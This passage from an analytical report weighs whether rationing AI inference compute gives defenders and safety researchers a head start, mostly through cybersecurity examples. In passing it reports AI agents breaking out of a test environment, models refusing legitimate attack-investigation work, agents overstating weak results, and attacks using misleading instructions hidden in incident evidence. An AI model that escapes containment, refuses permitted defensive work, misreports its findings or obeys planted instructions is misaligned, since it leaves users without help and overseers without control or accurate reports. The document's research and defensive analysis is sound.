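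The length of the head start depends on how much more vetted users can spend and how fast costs fall. Let ordinary users spend at most *b* on a task and vetted users *R* times as much. The most expensive task that vetted users can afford today costs *R* × *b*. If costs fall by a factor of *f* each year, the same task will cost *R* × *b* / *f*^*t* after *t* years. Ordinary users can afford it when that equals *b*, so:

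*t* = ln *R* / ln *f*

A 20-fold budget advantage matches the gap between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens in AISI's study of cyber tasks. The table also includes a 100-fold advantage.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Head start with 20 times the budget | Head start with 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Low end of Gundlach and colleagues | 22 months | 34 months |
| 10-fold | High end of Gundlach and colleagues | 16 months | 24 months |
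| 13-fold | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 14 months | 22 months |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median token price | 9 months | 14 months |
| 73-fold | Ruiloba Portilla | 8 months | 13 months |

No source makes this calculation for rationing, and it depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the cap actually limits outsiders' compute. Otherwise, almost anyone could afford the larger budget immediately, and there would be no head start. Partial evasion shortens the head start. An outsider who splits a task across five accounts without losing efficiency reduces a 20-fold disadvantage to 4-fold. If costs fall 10-fold a year, this cuts the head start from 16 months to 7.

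The formula also assumes that the general cap stays the same. If the provider doubled it every year to satisfy ordinary customers, a 20-fold advantage would last 12 months instead of 16. Increasing vetted users' budgets is a less efficient way to prolong the advantage. With a fixed cap and the same rate of cost decline, each doubling of their advantage adds only 3.6 months, so going from 20 to 100 times the ordinary budget would take five times as much compute to gain about eight months.

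The value of *f* depends on whether the cap limits spending or tokens. Under a spending cap, *f* is the yearly fall in the cost of a task. Under a token cap, *f* is the yearly fall in the number of tokens a task needs, and token prices don't matter. In Epoch's FrontierMath example, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year, while the number of tokens fell at a rate of about 25-fold a year. A 20-fold advantage would last 22 months under the spending cap but only 11 under the token cap. This single example suggests that an advantage can shrink faster under a token cap when newer models do more with each token. The provider could counter this by making each token of a stronger model count for more against the cap.

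Costs may not keep falling steadily either. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when developers released several cheaper models, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. A head start may therefore seem secure for months and then end with one release. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, which could push prices up. Models may also need to be a certain size to be good general-purpose agents, which would limit how far developers can cut costs by making them smaller.

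### A check against cyber tasks

The estimates above rely mostly on examination-style questions and ordinary software tasks, but AISI's cyber results allow a separate check. The 20-fold larger budget lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings. AISI has estimated that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with the smaller budget would reach a 14-hour horizon after about 13 months.

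This matches a yearly fall in cost of about 15-fold, slightly faster than Epoch's latest estimate. It is stronger evidence about attacks than a mathematics benchmark, but it uses narrow test tasks and assumes that the trend continues. The calculation should also use the trend for small budgets, since ordinary users would have small budgets. AISI found slower progress at small budgets than at large ones, so the head start would be longer if the 4.7-month estimate reflects larger budgets.

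Redwood's results suggest a shorter head start. Redwood limited agents' spending on each task to 1/32 of what a person would cost, and found that time horizons still doubled about every three months. At that rate, growing from 2 hours to 14 hours (2.8 doublings) takes a little over eight months. But Redwood's limit rose with task length, so an agent could spend seven times as much on a 14-hour task as on a 2-hour one. A provider's cap would stay fixed, so eight months is probably too short an estimate for users under a strict cap.

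### Spreading capabilities and a moving frontier

By the time ordinary users can afford today's capabilities, vetted users may have better ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences of more efficient compute: an access effect, in which more people can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, in which everyone, including those already ahead, can get better performance from the same investment. The paper is about training, but the argument also applies to inference.

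Suppose a vetted hospital security team can spend $2,000 on a task and an outsider can spend $100. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the outsider can afford the hospital team's original task after 16 months. By then, the hospital team can afford work that would originally have cost $40,000. It still has 20 times the outsider's budget, although the extra compute may help less if its model's performance has levelled off.

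The remaining gap helps protect the hospital if the team uses its larger budget to find flaws before the outsider does. But the outsider can now afford an attack that worked on the hospital's old equipment 16 months ago, and that attack will still work unless the hospital has since repaired the equipment.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can monitor the most advanced AI by concentrating on a small number of very large systems, but that keeping a particular dangerous ability away from terrorists gets harder every year because that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

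### Using a temporary lead

Even a short lead can be useful. Toner, a policy researcher, calls the gap between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples of preparation include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new AI capabilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. Much of this work doesn't require AI.

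According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability for a limited time, or researchers can lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier. Rationing compute could do both, because a cap would cause the delay and large budgets for safety testers would show them what ordinary users may be able to do a year or so later. Under the formula, a test with 20 times the general budget gives 14 to 22 months' warning at the best-supported rates of cost decline, if outsiders have no other way to get the capability.

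*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for preparing society to cope with AI capabilities after they spread. It argues that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more organisations develop advanced AI, and that such controls also obstruct beneficial uses. This supports a temporary cap that gives defenders time to make specific repairs, but not an indefinite one.

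Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. Operators of old infrastructure may need more time than they get, and very fast AI progress could create several new dangers at once. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience with that kind of problem. Her argument therefore supports a head start for defenders better than one for safety researchers, because a hospital can repair known flaws before an attack becomes cheap, while a safety researcher may not know what has to be solved or how long it will take.

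### Open-weight models

A provider's cap limits only people who need that provider's model. Once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, anyone with enough chips can run it for as many tokens as they want. The head start therefore lasts until the capability fits within the cap or outsiders get a suitable model elsewhere, whichever comes first.

Open-weight models will probably catch up before falling costs close the gap. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If a provider releases a model in January and gives defenders 20 times the normal budget, falling costs alone might not close the gap until the spring of the following year or later. But an open-weight model with similar skills could appear between May and August of the first year, and an attacker could then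 run it on rented chips without any token limit.

Outsiders could catch up even sooner by giving a weaker open model more compute. If tokens can substitute for training at the rate Ruiloba Portilla gives, an unlimited token budget could offset much of the gap in model quality. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better software for long agent runs could have this effect.

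On the hardest tasks, however, attackers may take longer than the average lag to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and medium costs, while closed models achieved most of the highest scores. An open model may also match a closed one on a short test but lose track of the task during a long run. McFadyen and colleagues used only Anthropic and OpenAI models in their main comparison of token budgets, so their results provide little evidence of how well open models use 50 million tokens.

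Powerful models also become small enough to run on ordinary computers. Epoch AI found that open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A home computer would run them slowly, though. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, it would need just under three hours to write the 500,000 output tokens in the earlier example of a 50-million-token run, and nearly four months for a thousand such runs, not counting the time to read the input. One determined person could attack a few targets from home, but would need much more hardware to search thousands of programs.

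Rationing compute on closed models would also push attackers towards open ones. The cap would then mostly restrict legitimate customers who want a supported service, an approved supplier or the strongest model.

### Distillation of high-compute outputs

Distillation can make an expensive capability cheap without better chips. A smaller model trained on a stronger model's successful long runs may complete similar tasks with cheaper tokens and less reasoning. Epoch AI gives this as one reason a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest it may help explain why costs fall fastest among the highest-scoring models.

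A provider can therefore undermine its own rationing scheme by using large inference budgets to produce training data for next year's inexpensive public model. Ordinary users will then get part of the capability under their normal cap. To preserve the defenders' head start, the provider would have to keep the dangerous part of that data out of the new model or delay the model's release.

Outsiders can also distil the model, but a cap makes this harder. An account with a small budget can collect many short answers, but it can't easily collect examples of a single agent working through a 50-million-token intrusion. Its owner would have to join several sessions together or get examples from someone with a larger budget. At about $42 per run, as in the earlier illustration, 100,000 long examples would cost $4.2 million. A well-funded AI company could pay that, so the cap would have to limit the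 company's access to prevent distillation.

Epoch notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and often do disproportionately well on benchmarks. An attacker's distilled model may handle familiar flaws but fail when a network differs from its training examples. A head start may therefore shrink gradually, with common attacks becoming cheap well before the most difficult ones.

### Stolen weights

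Theft of a closed model's weights could end the head start immediately. The thief would escape the provider's caps, identity checks and bans, and could try to remove the model's refusals through further training, but would still need chips to run it.

Ord thinks inference scaling makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable to a thief who wants to use them widely, because the thief still needs compute to run the model. A company that wanted to run 10,000 agents around the clock would need a very large supply of chips and the money to operate them, as well as the weights. Users of open-weight models also have to pay for inference, so the same reasoning applies to those models.

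Ord's warning about people who concentrate compute on a few dangerous tasks applies to stolen weights, because a criminal group planning a dozen intrusions doesn't need enough compute to serve millions of customers. High inference costs would therefore do more to stop a thief from building a business than from attacking a hospital. A provider that uses rationing to give defenders a head start also has to protect the weights for at least that long, because caps on customer accounts don't limit a stolen copy running elsewhere.

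## Does extra compute help defenders more than attackers?

Giving defenders larger inference budgets before everyone else makes sense only if they can use the compute to improve protection. They have the best chance when many organisations run the same software, because finding and fixing a flaw once can protect all of them. Attackers have the advantage when every organisation runs its own code, or when organisations are slow to install fixes. In biology, extra compute probably helps defenders less, since a treatment takes laboratory work and manufacturing as well as analysis.

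### Why expensive inference may favour attackers

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents the case that extra compute helps attackers more. Most older security tools cost almost nothing to run on one more computer, so a company could use them everywhere. When a model gets better results by running for hours, the defender's bill grows with the attack surface (every place an intruder might get in). A hospital group has to protect its patient records, payroll, building controls and thousands of laptops, while an attacker needs only one way in and can spend a whole budget on the part that looks weakest.

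Human expertise already works like this. Few companies can afford to have specialists examine everything they run, while attackers with the same skills can concentrate on one target. Cheap automated tools have partly made up for this disadvantage, but Withers worries that expensive ones won't. He also doubts that attackers will run out of flaws to find, because complex software contains an "effectively inexhaustible" number of them as long as people write it the way they do now.

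Withers says the effect depends on how much future tools gain from extra inference, and that it matters most for attackers with money and a strong motive. He thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance. He gives more space to the possibility that it favours attackers because that would be so destabilising, and says the evidence for it is not necessarily stronger.

His argument supports subsidising defenders' compute, although this is an inference from it. His own proposals include public investment in AI tools that make open-source code safer, and he discusses phased releases in which defenders first use a powerful tool on critical software. His argument also implies that a small subsidy may achieve very little. If defenders have the same budget as an attacker but must search 1,000 times as much code, doubling their budget still leaves them with 1/500 of what they need.

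Defenders also have to keep watch all the time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* calculates that running one unit of Microsoft's Security Copilot around the clock costs about $35,000 a year, while the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro solved AISI's attack tasks for 28 cents each. As the blog concedes, the first figure is the price of keeping capacity ready and the second is the price of a task, so their ratio means little.

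### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

Software companies can find and repair flaws in their own code before they release it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, expect this to give defenders the advantage in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and detect crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but open-source projects now rely on them for defence. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could benefit more in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

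Defenders also know more about their systems than attackers do. They have the source code and know how they configured each machine. With the source code, they can build a version of the program that reports illegal uses of memory, which separates real memory flaws from a model's false alarms. An attacker who has only the compiled program must first work out what it does, which takes more tokens.

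This second advantage is shrinking. Attackers can read open-source code too, and models have become good at analysing programs without the source. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product whose source code they did not have. Having the source also doesn't guarantee success. The security company Semgrep tested whether models could find mistakes in the rules about who may see or change what. On the largest business-style program, the models averaged about 20% on a score that combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct.

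Defenders' largest advantage may be that they can share their work. When the maintainers of a library (code that other programs reuse) fix a flaw, every user can install the fix. Breunig argues in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that companies relying on the same open-source library can all spend tokens securing it, which may make it safer than anything one of them could afford to write alone. Attackers usually work in secret, so they have fewer chances to share what they know.

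### What it costs to find a flaw

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on what it costs to find security flaws with AI. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program's source code on a machine isolated from the internet and asked it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent looked for possible flaws in the code, ran the program to test them and wrote a report. A final agent checked whether the reported flaws were real and important.

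About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total for all the runs is a better guide to the cost of finding such a flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old.

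These prices cover only the model's runs, not the contractors who checked reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers, or the maintainers' own time. They also come from searches of already heavily audited software, so a search of neglected code might find more for the same money.

The software around the model can matter more than the budget. Tech Trenches describes a comparison in which Semgrep ran the same model in three setups. Each real flaw cost 62 cents to find with Semgrep's own software, about 70 cents with a simple guided prompt, and $72.55 with another vendor's software. Semgrep has a commercial interest in that result, but if the figures are right, a defender using the most expensive setup would need 117 times the budget to find as many flaws as one using the cheapest.

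### One attacker and 1,000 systems

Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 searching one of 1,000 systems for flaws. The defenders don't know which system the attacker chose, so to search as deeply they have to spend $20,000 on each separate codebase. The $20,000 is what a real search of OpenBSD cost, but the rest of the example is hypothetical.

| What the 1,000 systems run | Defenders' total cost | Cost per system | Multiple of the attacker's spending |
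|---|---|---|---|
| Separate code | $20 million | $20,000 | 1,000 |
| The same 20 libraries | $400,000 | $400 | 20 |
| The same 20 libraries, plus a $1,000 check of each system's configuration | $1.4 million | $1,400 | 70 |

The last row is the most realistic. Secure libraries don't protect a system whose owner has left a default password in place, and defenders have to check each system for that separately.

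If each system has its own code, a half-price discount cuts the defenders' bill to $10 million, still 500 times what the attacker spends. A $1 million fund could search 50 of the systems fully, or all 1,000 to a twentieth of the attacker's depth. If the systems share 20 libraries, the same fund could fully search all 20 and have $600,000 left for configuration checks. Subsidies therefore achieve much more when systems share code. At the OpenBSD price, Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source projects would pay for 1,750 searches.

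Capping an attacker's compute can help defenders as much as a very large subsidy. If the cap limits the attacker to $1,000 of compute per target, defenders can match that on each of 1,000 separate systems for a total of $1 million, instead of $20 million without the cap. An attacker can undo this saving by using 20 accounts or a good enough open-weight model.

Sharing code also gives attackers a reason to spend more looking for flaws because, as Breunig notes, a flaw in a popular open-source package is worth more to them than one in a single company's private code. In the example, if attackers spend $1 million on each library instead of $20,000, the defenders' bill for 20 libraries goes back to $20 million.

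### When more spending on both sides helps defenders

Two people who search the same code equally hard may still find different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple mathematical model of this to study how an attacker's chances change when both sides invest more.

In their model, a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender puts in effort *D*, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws that the defender doesn't know about. The expected number is:

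zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The attacker finds *A* flaws, up to the total of *N*. For each one, the chance that the defender has missed it is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker new ones to exploit. Once each side is finding more than half of the flaws, extra searching leaves the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army that can fortify only half its border gains little, because the invader can go around, but with twice the resources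 it can fortify all of it.

Cheaper inference for everyone increases both sides' effort together, as in the table, which helps attackers until defenders have found about half the flaws. Rationing, if it works, increases the defender's effort while limiting the attacker's. In the formula, extra defensive effort reduces zero-days at every level until none are left, so a head start helps defenders even before they have found half the flaws.

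The more flaws a program has, the less extra compute helps its defender. Suppose a cap holds the attacker to 5 units of effort and the defender gets 20 times as much. If the program has 100 flaws, the expected number of zero-days is 4.75 when both sides have equal effort and falls to zero with the defender's advantage. If it has 10,000 flaws, the number falls only from just under 5 to 4.95. If Withers is right that flaws are practically inexhaustible, even a 20-fold advantage would barely reduce an attacker's options.

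That calculation assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but two people using the same model probably find many of the same ones. Carlini and colleagues assigned their agents different files partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. If both sides always found flaws in the same order, a defender who searched first and used at least as much compute would find every flaw the attacker could find, however many the program had. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that greater overlap favours defenders, and suggest that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by human experts.

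Withers also asks whether stronger AI systems find every flaw that weaker ones find, which nobody seems to have settled. If they don't, an attacker with a different open-weight model could find flaws that the defenders' model misses. Defenders would then do better to divide their compute among several models than to run the strongest one for longer.

The formula also leaves out the new flaws that any software release can add. Defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. They also have to match attackers' investment, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that "trailing-edge" organisations are slow to adopt better defences. Large technology companies may invest enough to reach the point where the curve favours defence, but a small clinic that spends nothing stays exposed.

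### Is security a contest of token spending?

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. The tested models were still making progress at that limit. Breunig concluded that to make a system safe, its owner has to use more tokens finding ways in than attackers will. He compared this to proof of work, in which computers earn cryptocurrency by doing enormous numbers of calculations. He expects programmers to add a "hardening" stage after writing and reviewing code, in which a model searches for flaws until the money runs out.

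The programmer who blogs as antirez replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. In proof of work, a computer tries numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and enough attempts will always succeed. Repeated runs of a model explore different paths through a program, but eventually they stop finding anything new. After that, the model's intelligence limits what it can find.

Antirez used the OpenBSD flaw as his example. To find it, a model has to identify a missing check and a calculation that can overflow, then work out that together they allow a situation that was supposed to be impossible. When he tried a weak open-weight model, it reported the missing check and the overflow but didn't work out how they combined. He concluded that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win". His trial shows that a model can identify both parts without finding the flaw, but one person's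 trial can't prove that more tokens would never help.

AISI's figures, as reported by Tech Trenches, partly support antirez. On AISI's attack simulations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nearly six times as many. Better models therefore helped much more than ten times the tokens. Carlini and colleagues found an even larger gap between models when they asked them to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

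Spending on compute matters more once a model has some chance of success. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help with a task the model can't do at all. So antirez is right about flaws beyond a model's understanding, and Breunig about those it finds occasionally. A cap on compute can slow attackers only on tasks they would occasionally complete. The developer has to withhold the model to keep them from finding the hardest flaws.

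Breunig's estimate of $12,500 per attempt is probably much too high. That is what 100 million tokens would cost at Mythos Preview's output price, but most of them would be repeated input, which is cheaper. Tech Trenches cites an estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of around £65 for a full attempt. A lower price makes it cheaper for defenders to match an attacker's search, but it also lets more attackers afford one.

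### Investigating an attack

Defenders also have to notice intrusions and work out what happened, and extra compute may help less with that than with searching code. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested the same models on attack and defence. For attack, they used 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. For defence, they used 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which the models had to answer by searching a company's computer records. They calculated how much of each model's score depended on spending more than $0.80 per task, up to a limit of $2.10.

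| Model | Gain on hacking challenges (points) | Gain on investigations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit on investigations to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money gives an agent more chances to recover from a false start in hacking challenges, but that in investigations, an agent that has already missed the important record often just makes more searches.

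This is weak evidence that compute favours attackers. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, and Opus already scored 91.3% on investigations at $0.80, so it had little room to improve. The questions have also been public for years, and Opus earned half the points from their wording alone, without access to any records, possibly because it had seen the answers in training. The budgets were also far smaller than those in AISI's studies.

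Compute may be even less useful when a defender has to decide whether to act. In the OpenSec test, agents responded to incidents in which an attacker had hidden misleading instructions in the evidence. GPT-5.2 acted to contain the threat every time, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%, according to Tech Trenches. A criminal loses little when an agent breaks something by mistake, but a hospital that shuts down the wrong system may have to turn patients away. Withers expects this difference to favour attackers as both sides rely more on AI.

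### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it and tell the maintainers privately. The maintainers write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Each organisation that uses the software then has to learn about the repair, test it and install it. Compute helps a great deal with finding flaws and somewhat with confirming and repairing them, but a hospital may still have to wait for permission to restart its medical equipment before it can install a repair.

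When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. The company was sending its most severe findings to human experts first to avoid flooding maintainers with reports. If a volunteer team can repair 10 flaws a month and receives 40 reports, its backlog grows by 30 a month. Giving the people who find flaws more inference compute makes the backlog grow faster.

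A well-staffed organisation can keep up much better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla has its own engineers, and browsers usually update themselves, so most users get the fixes without doing anything.

Elsewhere, installing repairs takes longer than finding flaws. Tech Trenches cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that the median time to fix a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. These figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview, so they don't show how organisations are coping with the extra reports.

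If extra compute cuts the time to find a flaw from ten days to one, but repair and installation still take 43 days, the total falls by 17%, from 53 days to 44. Halving the time for repair and installation would save more than twice as much time.

Publishing a repair can temporarily make organisations that are slow to update less safe. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed, and build an attack on anyone who hasn't updated. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview's 181 successes all used flaws that Mozilla had already repaired in the next version. Faster discovery by defenders therefore protects organisations that update quickly but gives attackers more known flaws to use against the rest. A head start has to be long enough for researchers to find the flaws and for slower organisations to install the repairs.

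Many of these organisations don't need an AI model to find their problems. In 2007, MITRE, a US non-profit, listed 13 "unforgivable" types of flaw that any competent developer should catch. Withers notes that most are still among the most dangerous and persistent weaknesses in software. A water utility that runs ten-year-old software with a known flaw would gain more from an engineer who can replace that software than from a billion tokens of AI inference.

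Sometimes model refusals hold defenders back. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because it involved analysing an attack. The team ran an open-weight model on its own hardware instead. More compute for Claude would not have helped, and most victims don't have the staff or equipment to do what Hugging Face did.

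### Why biology is different

Once a maintainer has repaired software, copying the repair costs almost nothing. A vaccine, by contrast, needs laboratory experiments, trials in people, factories and a way to reach patients. A biologist with 50 million tokens might design better candidates or choose better experiments, but cells and animals would still take just as long to respond. The improvement could easily be smaller than the 17% in the patching example, because the slow stages take months or years.

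Someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen must also do laboratory work, which is a serious obstacle. But they need to succeed only once, and may want the model's help with only a few difficult steps. A cap on compute won't prevent help that fits in a short answer. It could have more effect on longer work, such as a model designing proteins for days, though no test described here has measured this.

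Better AI may not let defenders counter every biological threat. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, someone designs a toxic agent with a fairly weak model, and a much stronger protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage, but a single study is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

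The case for rationing is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A provider may have good reasons to give vaccine researchers large inference budgets, but refusals, checks on who can use a biology model, and controls on laboratory materials address the risk of misuse more directly than capping everyone else's compute.

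## Would larger budgets speed up AI safety research?

Larger inference budgets would speed up safety research whose results a computer can score, such as searching for a model's failures or testing ways to correct them. They would help much less with judging whether a method will still work on a more capable model. Capability research probably includes more work that a computer can score, so the same budget may speed it up more than safety research. None of the evidence comes from a test of rationing.

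### What a computer can score

Much safety research concerns alignment, getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research into crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, and fuzzy tasks, which lack clear tests of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus, but their judgement is systematically wrong on others.

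Alignment research depends on several tasks of this last sort. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous model in a position to do harm and watch what happens, so they test something related, such as honesty under pressure, and decide what the result implies. They also have to combine many such results into an overall estimate of risk.

An agent can write 100 reports, but if no automatic score exists, a person still has to decide which to believe. Bowkis and colleagues expect that decision to get harder, because the errors that remain after agents are trained to win human approval are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

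More results also add less information when they share the same mistakes. If *n* results have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent results they are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the errors in research results have a correlation of 0.2, 100 results provide as much evidence as 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 provide as much as 5.0. The 0.2 figure is invented, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be correlated when the same model produces all the research. At that correlation, using ten times the compute to get 1,000 results instead of 100 would add almost nothing to a safety assessment, but it would make the assessment look much better supported.

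### Automated work on ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that inference compute can speed up safety research, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to correct in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, inventing facts, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

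Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five more agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with all five agents.

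Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap to 100%. The program took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even a single benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

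The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

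Chen and colleagues call this evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They warn that the results may not apply to open-ended research, and acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

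The agents needed little inference. Each cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, not counting the literature survey or the chips for training. One human researcher earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours. A university group could pay for this experiment at list price, and most inference caps that allow ordinary programming would also allow it.

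### Does the improvement carry over to real models?

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet had tuned its data to that audit, which covers only ten of the things that alignment training has to achieve.

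*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave more mixed results. It tested weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The study measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong model each method recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model calls.

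Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' leading methods with Anthropic's production training system and Claude Sonnet 4. The method gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the larger model, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on. More compute for the original search would have improved a score that was already close to its maximum, but it would not have shown whether the method worked with other models and data.

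### When the question is open-ended

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no automatic score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 each for model calls, and separate credits for chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

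The agents, which also used Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

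A larger budget could not have helped either agent, because both finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

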